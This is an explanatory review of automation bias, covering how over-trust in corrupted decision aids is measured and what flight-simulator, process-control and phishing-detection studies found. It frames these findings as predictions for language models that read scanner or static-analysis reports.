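# Automation bias under corrupted aids: do language models over-trust unreliable decision support as people do?

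## Automation bias and how over-trust in a decision aid is measured

Automation bias is the tendency of people who use an automated aid to rely on its output instead of searching for evidence and weighing it themselves. In a typical case, an office worker opens a fraudulent attachment because the virus scanner raised no warning, even though the sender's address was plainly odd.

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now do some of this work. A mail filter can give a model a suspicious message and a security scanner's report on its links. A code-review system can give a model a piece of software and the findings of a static analyser, a program that inspects code without running it. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, observe that the model is then in the position of the human user, which raises the question of whether it makes the same mistakes.

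Here, a decision aid is any system that gives a signal or recommendation to the person or model making a decision. The aid is corrupted if an experimenter, a fault or an attacker has made its output wrong or uninformative.

### Commission, omission, misuse and disuse

People with automated aids typically make two kinds of error. An error of commission is following the aid's wrong advice despite better evidence. An error of omission is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it, although other signs were in view. Mosier and colleagues found both in the 1990s when they studied pilots in a simulated cockpit, and they gave automation bias its name. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) connects the two errors with a distinction Meyer drew for warning systems. Compliance means acting on a warning, and reliance, in Meyer's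 narrow sense, means doing nothing because the system indicates that all is well. Undue compliance leads to errors of commission and undue reliance to errors of omission. Most other writers use "reliance" for both behaviors.

The distinction between following wrong advice and missing a threat blurs when an aid produces text. A smoke detector can only sound or stay silent, but a scanner's report may contain an explicit statement that a link is harmless. A user who believes that statement when it is false has both followed wrong advice and missed a threat. It is therefore safer to describe the signal separately from the user's error. A false alarm signals that something is harmful or faulty when it is not, and a false all-clear signals that something is safe or correct when it is not.

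Automation complacency is a narrower idea. It means checking an automated system too little because one assumes that it works. Alberdi and colleagues are wary of the term because researchers do not agree on what complacency is or how to measure it, and because the term implies that the operator is at fault before anyone has examined the cause. They cite Wickens and Dixon's argument that operators often know a tool is unreliable but rely on it anyway to save attention for other tasks. In their own case study of software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays, Alberdi and colleagues found automation bias among readers who said they mistrusted the software, so low stated trust does not rule the bias out.

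Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 review, *Humans and Automation*, uses two broader terms, misuse and disuse. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can show up as poor monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation, commonly caused by false alarms. Parasuraman and Riley attribute many false alarms to designers who chose a trade-off between false alarms and misses without considering the base rate, which is how often the hazard occurs. If a hazard is rare enough, most alarms will be false even when the detector is good, and operators learn to ignore them.

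The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines automation bias as a tendency to "overly rely on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information", and concludes that it persists with new AI tools. In one randomised experiment it cites, 2,784 people annotated data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. The size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions. Long-term studies are scarce, and researchers have little access to data on how people use these systems in practice. The report treats automation bias as a risk to human autonomy, and its evidence concerns human users.

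### Counting the errors

Take 100 emails. Twenty are phishing, that is, fraudulent messages that try to extract passwords or money, and 80 are honest. A reader without any aid flags 16 of the phishing emails and, by mistake, 4 of the honest ones. Three ratios describe this performance:

- Precision is the share of flagged emails that really are phishing: 16 of 20, or 0.80.
- Recall is the share of phishing emails that the reader flags: 16 of 20, or 0.80 again.
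- Specificity is the share of honest emails that the reader correctly leaves alone: 76 of 80, or 0.95.

Suppose the reader follows a corrupted aid. In one version, the aid raises false alarms on 12 legitimate emails that the reader would have cleared. In another, it gives false all-clears on 8 phishing emails that the reader would have caught. The table also shows the results when the aid makes both sets of errors.

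| Signals the reader follows | Phishing flagged (of 20) | Honest flagged (of 80) | Precision | Recall | Specificity | Log-loss | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| 12 false alarms | 16 | 16 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| 8 false all-clears | 8 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Both | 8 | 16 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.60 |

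False alarms lower precision and specificity but don't change recall. False all-clears halve recall and don't change specificity, but they also lower precision, because a smaller share of the flagged emails is real phishing. A fall in precision could therefore come from either kind of error. Recall and specificity can be used to tell the two apart, because recall depends only on the harmful cases and specificity only on the harmless ones. Liu and Gao report recall and specificity separately for the same reason.

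Another weakness of precision is that it changes with the mix of cases. With the same skill, the unaided reader in the table would reach a precision of 0.94 on a set in which half the emails were phishing, but only about 0.25 if 2% were. Experimenters often use balanced sets. In *APOLLO*, for instance, Desolda, Greco and Viganò (2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on 4,000 emails, half of them phishing. Precision on such a set is a poor guide to precision in an ordinary inbox. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can also mislead, because someone who never flagged anything would still judge 80 of the 100 emails in the example correctly.

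The last two columns need probabilities as well as verdicts. Log-loss is the average, over all emails, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the true answer. The penalty for an email is 0.11 if that probability was 90%, 2.30 if it was 10%, and 4.61 if it was 1%, so lower scores are better. The figures in the table assume that the reader is 90% confident in every verdict. If the reader who followed the 12 false alarms had been 99% confident instead, log-loss would have risen from 0.54 to 0.93 with the same verdicts. This makes log-loss useful for studying corrupted aids, which can make users more certain of mistakes they were already making. With GPT-4o, stronger false scanner votes increased log-loss steeply but hardly changed accuracy.

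ROC AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen phishing email gets a higher phishing score than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting half. The curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the threshold for flagging changes. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that honest emails tend to get higher phishing scores than phishing emails do. Because ROC AUC depends only on the order of the scores, the jump from 90% to 99% confidence would leave it unchanged.

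### How much weight a signal deserves

None of these measures settles whether the reader was wrong to trust the aid. Good aids are sometimes wrong, and a sensible user will then be wrong along with them. What a claim of over-trust needs is a standard for how far a signal ought to move the user's opinion, and Bayes' rule provides one:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. The prior odds are the odds before the signal arrives, and the posterior odds are the odds after. The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting the signal if the email is phishing, divided by the probability of getting it if the email is honest.

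Suppose an email has a 4% chance of being phishing, judging by its text, which is odds of 1 to 24. A scanner that catches 90% of phishing and wrongly flags 2% of legitimate email flags it. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.02 = 45, so the odds become 45 to 24, and the probability of phishing rises to about 65%. Counting emails gives the same answer. Among 1,000 emails like this one, 40 are phishing and 960 are legitimate. The scanner flags 36 of the phishing emails and about 19 of the legitimate ones, so about 65% of the flagged emails (36 out of 55) are phishing.

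If a poor scanner with a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 30% flags the same email, the likelihood ratio is only 2. The flag therefore raises the probability from 4% to about 8%.

A reader who believes the good scanner's flag will be wrong about a third of the time, but is still right to judge phishing more likely than not. Following a wrong signal always produces a wrong answer, but it is a bias only when the user gives the signal more weight than its reliability warrants. A reader who jumps from 4% to 65% on the poor scanner's flag shows this bias, because they treat a signal with a ratio of 2 as if the ratio were 45.

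The same arithmetic applies when the scanner raises no flag. The good scanner misses 10% of phishing and correctly passes 98% of honest mail, so an all-clear from it cuts the probability of phishing from 4% to about 0.4%. It makes sense to check such emails less carefully, even though a few will be phishing. Alberdi and colleagues call this "normative reliance": a rational user of a sensitive tool learns that no flag usually means no problem, searches less where there is no flag, and misses a few problems they would have caught alone. The user may still miss fewer problems overall than they did without the tool. A single error of omission therefore does not prove complacency.

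Researchers who apply the rule face three complications. First, the hit rate and false-alarm rate must hold for the kind of email being judged. If the scanner reacts to the same suspicious wording that the reader has already noticed, multiplying by 45 counts that wording twice. Second, the best decision depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If a missed phishing email does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, the best policy is to flag any email with more than about a 5% chance of being phishing, so even the poor scanner's 8% justifies a flag. A verdict alone can therefore look like over-trust when the belief behind it was reasonable, and stated probabilities are better evidence where an experiment collects them. Third, over-trust means giving an aid more weight than its known or knowable reliability warrants, so the user must have some way of knowing how reliable the aid is.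 Someone using a scanner for the first time, with no track record to go on, can only guess.

Much of the research on people treats reliance as appropriate if the user accepts advice when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) calls this outcome-graded reliance and objects that it judges a decision by whether the advice was right, which nobody knew when the decision was made. Under the alternative, strategy-graded reliance, it is appropriate to defer to an adviser whose expected performance is better than the user's own. A user who accepts a rare piece of wrong advice from such an adviser has over-relied by the outcome standard but relied appropriately by the strategy standard.

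*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the outcome standard can also contradict itself. When people with an AI adviser do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, they would apparently have gained from following it more. Yet researchers who sort the same decisions by outcome often find that most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, and report over-reliance. Guo and colleagues instead look only at cases where the person's initial judgement differs from the AI's recommendation. They define the reliance level as the share of those cases in which the person goes with the AI. The person over-relies if that share is higher than a rational Bayesian decision-maker's would be with the same information.

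This lets them split the damage into two parts. Take 100 yes-or-no cases in which a person and an aid disagree, so that exactly one of them is right each time. In 60 cases the available information favours the aid, which is then right 90% of the time. In the remaining 40 the aid is right only 20% of the time. An ideal decision-maker follows the aid in the 60 cases and overrules it in the 40, and on average gets 86 right. Suppose a real person follows the aid 80 times, in 55 of the favourable cases and 25 of the unfavourable ones, and gets 67 right. An ideal decision-maker who had to follow the aid exactly 80 times would still get 74. The gap of 12 between 86 and 74 is the *reliance loss*, the price of following too often. The gap of 7 between 74 and 67 is the *discrimination loss*, the price of following in the wrong cases. (Guo and colleagues then divide both by the gain that an ideal decision-maker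 gets over always siding with the better of the two advisers, here 24, which gives 0.50 and 0.29.)

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on people, shows why the split matters. It reports "appropriate reliance" of 61.8% when participants saw only the AI's overall advice, and 66.9% when they also saw explanations and separate advice for each type of input. The advice was right on 75% of trials, so anyone who followed every recommendation without reading it would have scored 75%. The score rose because participants followed the advice more often; they were no better at telling good advice from bad.

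### Four ways to corrupt an aid

What an experiment can reveal about over-trust depends heavily on how the experimenter spoils the aid.

Many experiments on people use an aid that is usually right and occasionally wrong. Its likelihood ratio is still well above 1, so users should still give it weight, and following it into a single error is weak evidence of bias. The evidence is stronger when users also have better information, as in the cockpit simulations, where participants knew that the aid could fail and that their other instruments could not.

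An aid can also be wrong every time. A user who knew this could reverse every signal, treating a flag as strong evidence that an email is honest. Users in such experiments generally do not know it. They have no feedback and no track record to go on, so their only warning is that the signal conflicts with the email's content. A user with good reason to trust scanners in general may rationally follow the scanner anyway. High error rates under this kind of corruption therefore show how strongly a signal can outweigh content, but they do not by themselves show that the user gave the signal too much weight.

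Uninformative signals allow a cleaner test of over-trust. If a signal is equally likely for harmful and harmless cases, its likelihood ratio is 1, the posterior should equal the prior, and any consistent shift away from the user's unaided judgement is a mistake. Desolda and colleagues created a condition close to this using reputation data, which are third-party reports on whether an address or file is known to be harmful. The condition imitates the first hours of an attack, when no security scanner has yet rated a link harmless or malicious. The missing ratings may still carry some information, because a long-established honest site would normally have collected some favourable votes, and a reader might reasonably find their absence odd.

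Varying the strength of the signal shows whether users respond to the amount of evidence or only to its presence. In the same experiment, the number of scanners that flagged a link as malicious was 6, 12, 19 or 25, and the number that rated a link harmless ranged from 22 to 87. The votes were correct in some conditions and swapped in others. A user who reacts the same way to 6 malicious votes as to 25 is ignoring the amount of evidence. It is harder to say how much more 25 votes should count than 6, because scanners that draw on the same blocklists do not provide independent evidence.

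In any of these designs, it also matters whether the user can catch the error from the material at hand. Liu and Gao wrote their false notes so that a user could disprove them by reading the code. According to one note, line 12 contains a safety check, but the line contains only an instruction to exit the function. A user who accepts that note has made a mistake, however reliable the analyser usually is, because reading the line would have revealed the error. Such cases allow separate tests of checking, which is judging whether a signal is right, and use, which is letting that judgement govern the decision. A user who spots the false note but still gives the verdict it points to has failed only at use.

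## People flying a simulator with an aid that sometimes fails

Much of the early evidence on automation bias comes from flight simulators, where experimenters control when the aid fails and what else the person can see at that moment. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared students who had an automated aid with students who did the same tasks without one. Skitka's *Automation*, the final report to NASA on this line of research, contains details of the experiment and several follow-ups.

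### Students with and without an aid

Eighty undergraduates took part, and half of them had the aid. Their screen had four parts. In the first, they used a joystick to keep a moving circle lined up with a symbol for their aircraft. This task ran continuously and needed the most attention. The second was a map where the aircraft moved past red and blue triangles, and participants had to press a matching button at each one. The third held gauges whose pointers sometimes drifted into a red zone. Participants had to press a gauge's own button when it alone was in the red, and a reset button when three were. If nobody pressed anything, the gauges returned to normal after ten seconds. In the fourth part, the aided group received messages that announced events and recommended a response.

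Each person flew eight flights of just over eight minutes, with 100 events in all. The aid gave correct advice on 88 of them. On six it gave no prompt, although the gauges or the map showed that action was needed. On another six it recommended an action that the gauges or the map contradicted. The experimenters told the aided group that the aid could miss events and give faulty information, and that the other instruments were always accurate. Participants who saw the aid disagree with a gauge therefore knew that the aid was wrong.

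| What the aid did | Events | Correct, aided group | Correct, unaided group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave correct advice | 88 | 83.0 (94%) | 71.9 (82%) |
| Gave no prompt | 6 | 3.6 (59%) | 5.8 (97%) |
| Gave wrong advice | 6 | 2.1 (35%) | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aided group missed 41% of the events the aid failed to announce, while the unaided group missed 3% of them. The true gap may be wider, because Skitka counted any reaction to these events, even pressing the wrong button, as noticing them. When the aid gave wrong advice, participants followed it 65% of the time. Only one person resisted all six wrong recommendations, and 23% followed all six. The unaided group had no advice to follow and so could not make errors of commission, but its overall total implies that it handled nearly all of those six events correctly.

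Participants without automation outperformed those with it, as the published abstract reports, but only on the 12 events where the aid failed. Over all 100 events, the aided group did better because the aid was usually right and its prompts alerted people to events that the unaided group overlooked. The aid raised the success rate by about 13 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by about 52 when it failed. If those effects held for a less reliable aid, it would stop helping once it failed on roughly one event in five.

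The aid was 94% reliable both in announcing events and in giving correct directions, but participants put both figures at about 82%, so an inflated opinion of the aid does not explain their errors. Errors of both kinds were more common among people who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map, and among people who felt that it made their own responses more accurate. For most events, the aid did make responses more accurate.

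### Professional pilots

Undergraduates with a few minutes of practice might be unusually willing to let a computer do the work. In *Automation bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which electronic displays replace most of the traditional dials. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. During one flight, the crew-alerting system falsely reported an engine fire.

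Before the flights, the pilots had been reminded that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. Nearly all of them shut the engine down anyway. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, they said that an alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

This result has no baseline like the student experiment's, because a cockpit without the alerting system has no false alert to follow. Aviation Today cites a separate experiment that comes closer to a comparison, in which 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, against 25% of pilots with traditional paper checklists.

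Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots describing how they had reached their decisions were likely to "remember" cues that they would have expected to see but that had not been there. A pilot may therefore sincerely report having confirmed a fire without having done so. This makes interviews a poor way to find out whether people check their aids and is a reason to record what they look at.

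### Failing to look, or looking and disbelieving

A person could follow wrong advice without looking at the gauges, or they could look, see the conflict and side with the computer. Each case would need a different remedy, so Skitka designed three further studies to separate them. Participants read about an emergency in which a computer and a set of gauges disagreed, and chose which to follow. The text included both readings and the reliability of both sources, so participants did not have to search for anything.

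In the aircraft version, 70 students imagined hearing a loud bang and smelling smoke. The computer indicated a fire in engine 1, while the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Each student made 18 choices, covering every combination of a computer that was 90%, 80% or 50% reliable, gauges with the same three levels, and an airport that was near or far. Skitka scored each choice +1 for the computer and −1 for the gauges. Because both sources had the same mix of reliabilities, a group with no preference would average zero, and the students averaged 0.01. When one source was more reliable than the other, most students followed the more reliable one.

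The average score was −0.01 in a car scenario with 69 students and 0.04 in a nuclear power scenario with 61. Skitka concluded that people do not generally discount evidence from ordinary instruments. In the simulator, they go wrong by acting on the computer's message before looking for other evidence. However, the averages hide some variation. In the aircraft version, the scores formed two clusters, one of people who leaned towards the computer and one of people who leaned towards the gauges.

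These studies also found a bias toward action. In the car and nuclear scenarios, one source recommended action and the other implied that nothing was wrong, and people tended to follow the one that recommended action. In the nuclear scenario, the average was 0.36 when the computer recommended a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges did. In the simulator, the aid always recommended an action, while the gauges generally implied no action or a different one. Some of the 65% commission rate may therefore reflect a preference for action rather than deference to a computer.

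The written scenarios provide only limited evidence about the simulator. They made the gauges as conspicuous as the computer's message, but they also removed the time pressure and the joystick, and gave the reliabilities as numbers beside each choice. Any of these changes could have helped people choose well.

### Steady and varying reliability

Raja Parasuraman's group studied a related failure. In their setup, the automation normally fixes problems by itself, and the person has to step in when it does not. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested 40 people in two experiments, reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993). *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) is an earlier account of the work with the first 24 people and describes the procedure.

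Participants tracked a target with a joystick and pumped fuel between tanks while an automated routine monitored four meters. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block. When the routine detected one, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the drifting pointer and press a key.

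For half of the participants, the routine's reliability was constant, and it caught either 14 or 9 of the 16 malfunctions in every block. For the other half, it switched between these two levels every ten minutes. Parasuraman's group expected constant reliability to do more harm. They drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment, a fixed attitude that people form when they first encounter a device and that strengthens each time they encounter it unchanged.

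The two groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but they did in each of the next eleven. People with the varying routine soon caught more than 80% of its failures, while detection stayed low among people with the steady one. In the last 20 minutes the experimenters switched the routine off, leaving people to catch all 16 malfunctions in each block themselves. The steady group improved but still caught fewer than the varying group.

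Parasuraman and colleagues could rule out several simpler explanations for the varying group's better monitoring. Both groups had detected malfunctions equally well when they monitored by hand. The varying group did not respond more slowly or do worse at tracking and fuel management. It also did not see more failures, because a routine that alternates between catching 14 malfunctions and catching 9 misses as many on average as the two steady routines taken together.

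More surprisingly, the people whose steady routine missed seven malfunctions in every block did no better or worse than those whose routine missed two. One would expect a careful person to watch the worse routine more closely. But each subgroup had so few people that a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected.

In the other experiment, participants only watched the meters. Parasuraman and colleagues found that they detected failures very efficiently, and that it made no difference whether the aid's reliability was steady or varying. The failures were therefore easy enough to see, but people missed them when they also had to track a target and manage fuel.

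### Attention as the common cause

Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed these findings in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). Researchers had usually treated complacency as a problem of monitoring and automation bias as a mental shortcut in decision-making. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that the two overlap and that attention is central to both.

On this account, a person with several tasks has to divide limited attention among them. When an aid appears to be handling one task, the person gives more attention to the others and less to the raw evidence for the automated one. The size of this shift depends on the person's attitude to automation, the workload, and how reliable and consistent the aid has been. Each skipped check that has no bad consequences makes the next one easier to skip, while noticing a failure has the opposite effect.

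The same loss of attention can then cause either kind of error. A person who doesn't look at the relevant gauge can miss a problem the aid failed to flag, or obey a wrong warning that the gauge contradicts. Parasuraman and Manzey also allow for people who look at the right instrument but take in so little that the reading doesn't affect their decision. A record of where someone looked is therefore better evidence than an interview, but it doesn't prove that they checked.

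The account fits the contrast between one task and several, and it fits Skitka's scenarios, where the errors disappeared once nobody had to look for the evidence. It fits less well with a study of crews that Skitka ran with 144 students. Forty-eight of them flew the simulator alone, and the rest flew in pairs in which the co-pilot shared responsibility for monitoring. Pairs made as many errors of both kinds as individuals did, even though a second person should make more attention available. However, the co-pilots also had multiplication problems to solve. Skitka also points to social loafing, the tendency of people to try less hard when they share a task, which may also apply to a task shared with a computer. That would help explain why errors were associated with a feeling of having off-loaded responsibility.

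The review found complacency and automation bias in both experts and novices. Later studies examine this pattern in radiologists, using medical images. The review also concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias.

### How much checking is enough

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to treating missed failures as proof of complacency, because even a rational user of a good aid will miss some problems. To call someone complacent, a researcher has to show that the person checked less often than was optimal, which requires knowing the optimal rate.

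The objection has some force in Parasuraman's simulation. A malfunction lasted ten seconds, so a person who glanced at the meters every 20 seconds would catch about half of the routine's failures. Catching them all would require looking every ten seconds, or 60 times in a block. With the better routine, those 60 glances would reveal two failures, and each glance would take attention from the joystick and the fuel pumps. The experimenters had also told participants to focus on those two tasks, but also that the routine was not completely reliable and needed supervision.

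In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* (2004), Bagheri and Jamieson used a model that scores each way of dividing attention to find the best strategy for a simulation of this kind. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. They then applied the model to data from an earlier experiment. People with steady, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than others, as complacent people would. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should have made it worse as they grew used to the automation. Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that complacency did not fit the data.

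One reply is to measure checking directly. Manzey's group used a simulated process-control plant in which an aid diagnosed faults. For each diagnosis, the researchers knew which readings an operator would need to confirm it, and they could record which ones the operator opened. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) found that operators verified the aid's diagnoses less fully than they needed to, and that those who followed a false diagnosis tended to be the ones who had checked least. This method detects incomplete verification without relying on missed failures, but it does not quite meet Moray and Inagaki's standard, because complete verification takes time and an operator with a good aid might reasonably settle for less.

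The student experiment gives better evidence on whether relying on the aid freed attention for other tasks. Skitka found no significant difference in how well the aided and unaided students tracked the target. If the aided students had skipped the gauges to concentrate on the joystick, they should have tracked it better. The unaided students watched the gauges and the map and caught 97% of the critical events. The aided students seem to have given up most of that vigilance without tracking any better.

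For Parasuraman's result, the objection would also have to explain why the steady and varying groups differed when they faced the same number of failures on average. A person whose aid keeps changing learns more by checking the meters again, so it may be best for them to check more often. This could explain some of the gap, but it hardly explains why the steady group didn't catch up after the routine had stopped working altogether and they had to find every malfunction themselves.

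### What reduced the errors

Making people accountable for their decisions reduces automation bias in some conditions. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) tested this remedy with two groups of participants in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*. In a later experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), students who were told they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. People direct their effort toward what they are accountable for, so accountability is useful when it rewards checking.

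When Mosier and colleagues tried the same approach with professional pilots, imposing accountability had no significant effect. However, pilots who reported feeling accountable, whichever condition they were in, were more likely to compare the automation with other cues and less likely to make errors. The researchers found this pattern only when they went back over the data. Feeling responsible may make pilots check more, or careful pilots may just both check more and feel more responsible. Imposing accountability may also have had little effect because professionals already feel accountable.

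Telling people to check an aid does little. In her study of crews, Skitka gave participants one of three kinds of training. Some learned that they could verify the aid's directions against the gauges and the map, some learned that they must, and some learned about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. Out of six wrong directions, the "could verify" group followed 3.84 on average, the "must verify" group 3.31, and the group taught about errors 2.59. Only the last group did significantly better than the others. Displaying the word "Verify" next to every direction made no difference. None of the training reduced errors of omission.

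Even the best of these groups followed 43% of the wrong directions. Parasuraman and Manzey are therefore right that training does not prevent the bias, but that does not mean it has no effect.

Experiencing an aid's failures changes people's behaviour more than a warning does, at least for some kinds of error. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey exposed some operators to rare false diagnoses during training. These operators later checked the aid more thoroughly than those who had only been told it could fail, though some still did not check enough. In a second experiment with 24 people, reported in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had the aid miss some faults during training and raise no alarm. Participants who experienced these misses later relied less on the absence of an alarm and made fewer errors of omission, but they still trusted the aid's diagnoses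 as much as before and made as many errors of commission.

People thus seem to learn that an aid fails in a particular way, rather than that it is unreliable in general. They can at least learn this quickly. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed and whether that failure was their first or second. They found that failures affected people more than the aid's successes did.

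### Predictions for other decision-makers

If these findings hold beyond the cockpit, users of a corrupted aid should do worse on the cases it gets wrong than they would have done alone. This may happen even if the aid improves their average performance. To detect it, an experimenter has to give the same cases to the same kind of decision-maker without the aid.

The attention account holds that people err because they do not look at the contrary evidence, so errors should shrink when the aid's signal and that evidence appear side by side and the decision-maker knows how reliable each one is. A language model that receives an email and a scanner's report in the same prompt is already close to that condition, since it has no aircraft to fly at the same time and no second screen to check. If it still follows a false report, a shortage of attention in Parasuraman and Manzey's sense would be a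 poor explanation. The model would be giving the report too much weight, which Skitka's students on average did not do, or failing to act on evidence it had taken in.

A long run of steady performance by the aid should also make users less watchful, while noticing a failure should make them more watchful, mainly for failures of the same kind. Neither effect can arise in a decision-maker that has no record of the aid's earlier performance.

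Simply telling a decision-maker to verify should have little effect, though describing the specific errors to avoid should have somewhat more. The pilots' answers also suggest that stating the rule correctly, or confidently claiming to have followed it, is not good evidence that a decision-maker checked. A better test is to change only the signal and see whether the decision changes with it.

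## People judging phishing emails with an unreliable detector

A person who reads an email next to a phishing detector's verdict is in much the same position as a language model that receives an email and reputation data together. If a shortage of attention is the only cause of automation bias, people should show little of it here, because both pieces of evidence are on one screen and they have no other task.

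People judge phishing emails fairly well without help. In *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, a study of individual differences, participants who knew they were looking for phishing correctly judged about three in four of both the phishing and the genuine emails. They chose to look for more information before deciding for only 8% of the phishing emails and 7% of the genuine ones.

### Reading about reliability and experiencing it

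A user can learn how reliable a detector is from a stated figure, which psychologists call description, or by seeing how often it is right in use, which they call experience. Studies of gambles had found that people choose differently depending on which they get, particularly when some events are rare. Chen, Mishler and colleagues (2018), in *The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust*, looked for the same gap in phishing detection.

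In two experiments, people judged emails with the help of an automated detector. The experiments varied the detector's reliability, whether participants read a description of that reliability, and whether they received feedback. The task had an easy and a difficult version. *Human Trust in Automation in a Phishing Context* (Chen, Proctor and Li, 2016), an earlier outline of this research, distinguishes a subjective measure of trust, the participant's rating of how trustworthy the detector is, from an objective one, whether the participant follows the detector's advice.

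The detector's reliability had a large effect on how well people judged the emails, although the benefit of a more reliable detector seemed to depend on how hard the task was. Feedback brought both people's reported trust and how far they followed the advice closer to what the detector's reliability justified. A description increased reported trust but did not change how far people followed the advice.

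In Skitka's written scenarios, by contrast, most students followed the more reliable source once they had read the figures. Those students had a figure for each source. Someone who reads that a phishing detector is right 60% of the time has no figure for their own accuracy, so they can't tell whose judgement to prefer. Feedback after each email shows them how often each is right, which may be why it changed behaviour when the description did not.

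Chen's group later compared detectors that make different kinds of error, in work that includes *Automation Error Type and Methods of Communicating Automation Reliability Affect Trust* (Chen, Mishler and Hu, 2021). In one online experiment, 510 people each classified 20 emails. The detector labelled every email as phishing or legitimate and made either two mistakes (90% accuracy) or eight (60%). Its mistakes were all false alarms for some participants and all missed phishing emails for others. The experimenters also varied whether participants read the detector's exact accuracy and whether they got immediate feedback.

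People made more accurate decisions when the detector was more reliable and when they received feedback. The description alone did not improve accuracy, and the type of error did not affect it. People agreed with the detector less often when its errors were false alarms than when they were false all-clears. With the 60% detector, false all-clears led people to agree more often than they should have, and feedback reduced this excess agreement.

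A false alarm gives the reader a reason to search the email, which may reveal that nothing is wrong, but a false all-clear gives no reason to search. The experimenters concluded that if a detector has to be unreliable, false alarms are preferable to false all-clears. They based this on the agreement rates, since people made about as many correct decisions with either type of error.

### Compliance and reliance

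Research on alarms in other settings often finds the opposite, that false alarms do more damage. Much of it builds on Meyer's distinction between compliance, which means acting when an aid gives an alarm, and reliance, which he uses narrowly to mean taking no action when it gives no alarm.

In Meyer's account, false alarms and misses reduce different behaviours because they are evidence about different signals. After many false alarms, a user has good reason to doubt the next alarm but no reason to doubt the aid's silence. Compliance should therefore fall, meaning that the user responds to alarms slowly or not at all. Researchers call this the "cry wolf" effect. After many misses, the user has reason to doubt the silence but can still believe the alarms. Reliance should then fall, and the user keeps watching the raw data at the expense of other work.

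*Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (Dixon and Wickens, 2006) tested this with 32 people in one experiment and 24 in another, including some licensed pilots. Participants flew a simulated drone, searched for targets and monitored the drone's gauges, helped by an aid that sounded an alert when it detected a fault. Schuler (2024), who reviews this research in the doctoral dissertation *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, describes the unreliable aids as 67% reliable, with five false alarms or five misses added to ten real failures. People whose aid gave false alarms handled system failures worse, and people whose aid missed failures did worse on their other tasks. Dixon and Wickens concluded that compliance and reliance are relatively independent.

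Five errors per person is not many. A follow-up, *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), used 32. Students tracked a target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. In 40 of 80 half-minute trials, the gauge left its safe range and the student had to press a key. Four groups of eight students took part, one without an aid, one with a perfect aid, and two with aids that were right 60% of the time. One of the poor aids made only false alarms and the other only misses. The experimenters told students which kind of error to expect, and the screen flashed green or red after each trial to show whether they had responded correctly.

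| Aid | Agreed with true alarms | Agreed with false alarms | Agreed with correct silence | Agreed with misses | Detection (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 96% | – | 93% | – | 3.20 |
| 32 false alarms | 93% | 35% | 92% | – | 2.04 |
| 32 misses | 100% | – | 82% | 5% | 2.61 |

The last column gives d′ ("d-prime"), a measure of how well a person separates real failures from normal readings. Guessing gives 0.

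The misses caused hardly any errors of omission. Students overlooked 5% of the failures that the aid had missed, and a d′ of 3.03 implies that unaided students with no bias toward either response would overlook 6% or 7%. They caught the rest by watching the gauge, which made their tracking worse. False alarms misled students more often. Students accepted 35% of them, about five times the rate at which unaided students would have raised false alarms. Yet only 40 of this aid's 72 alarms were real, so an alarm should have raised the probability of a failure only from 50% to 56%. Students knew that the aid gave false alarms, had feedback after every trial and could read the gauge.

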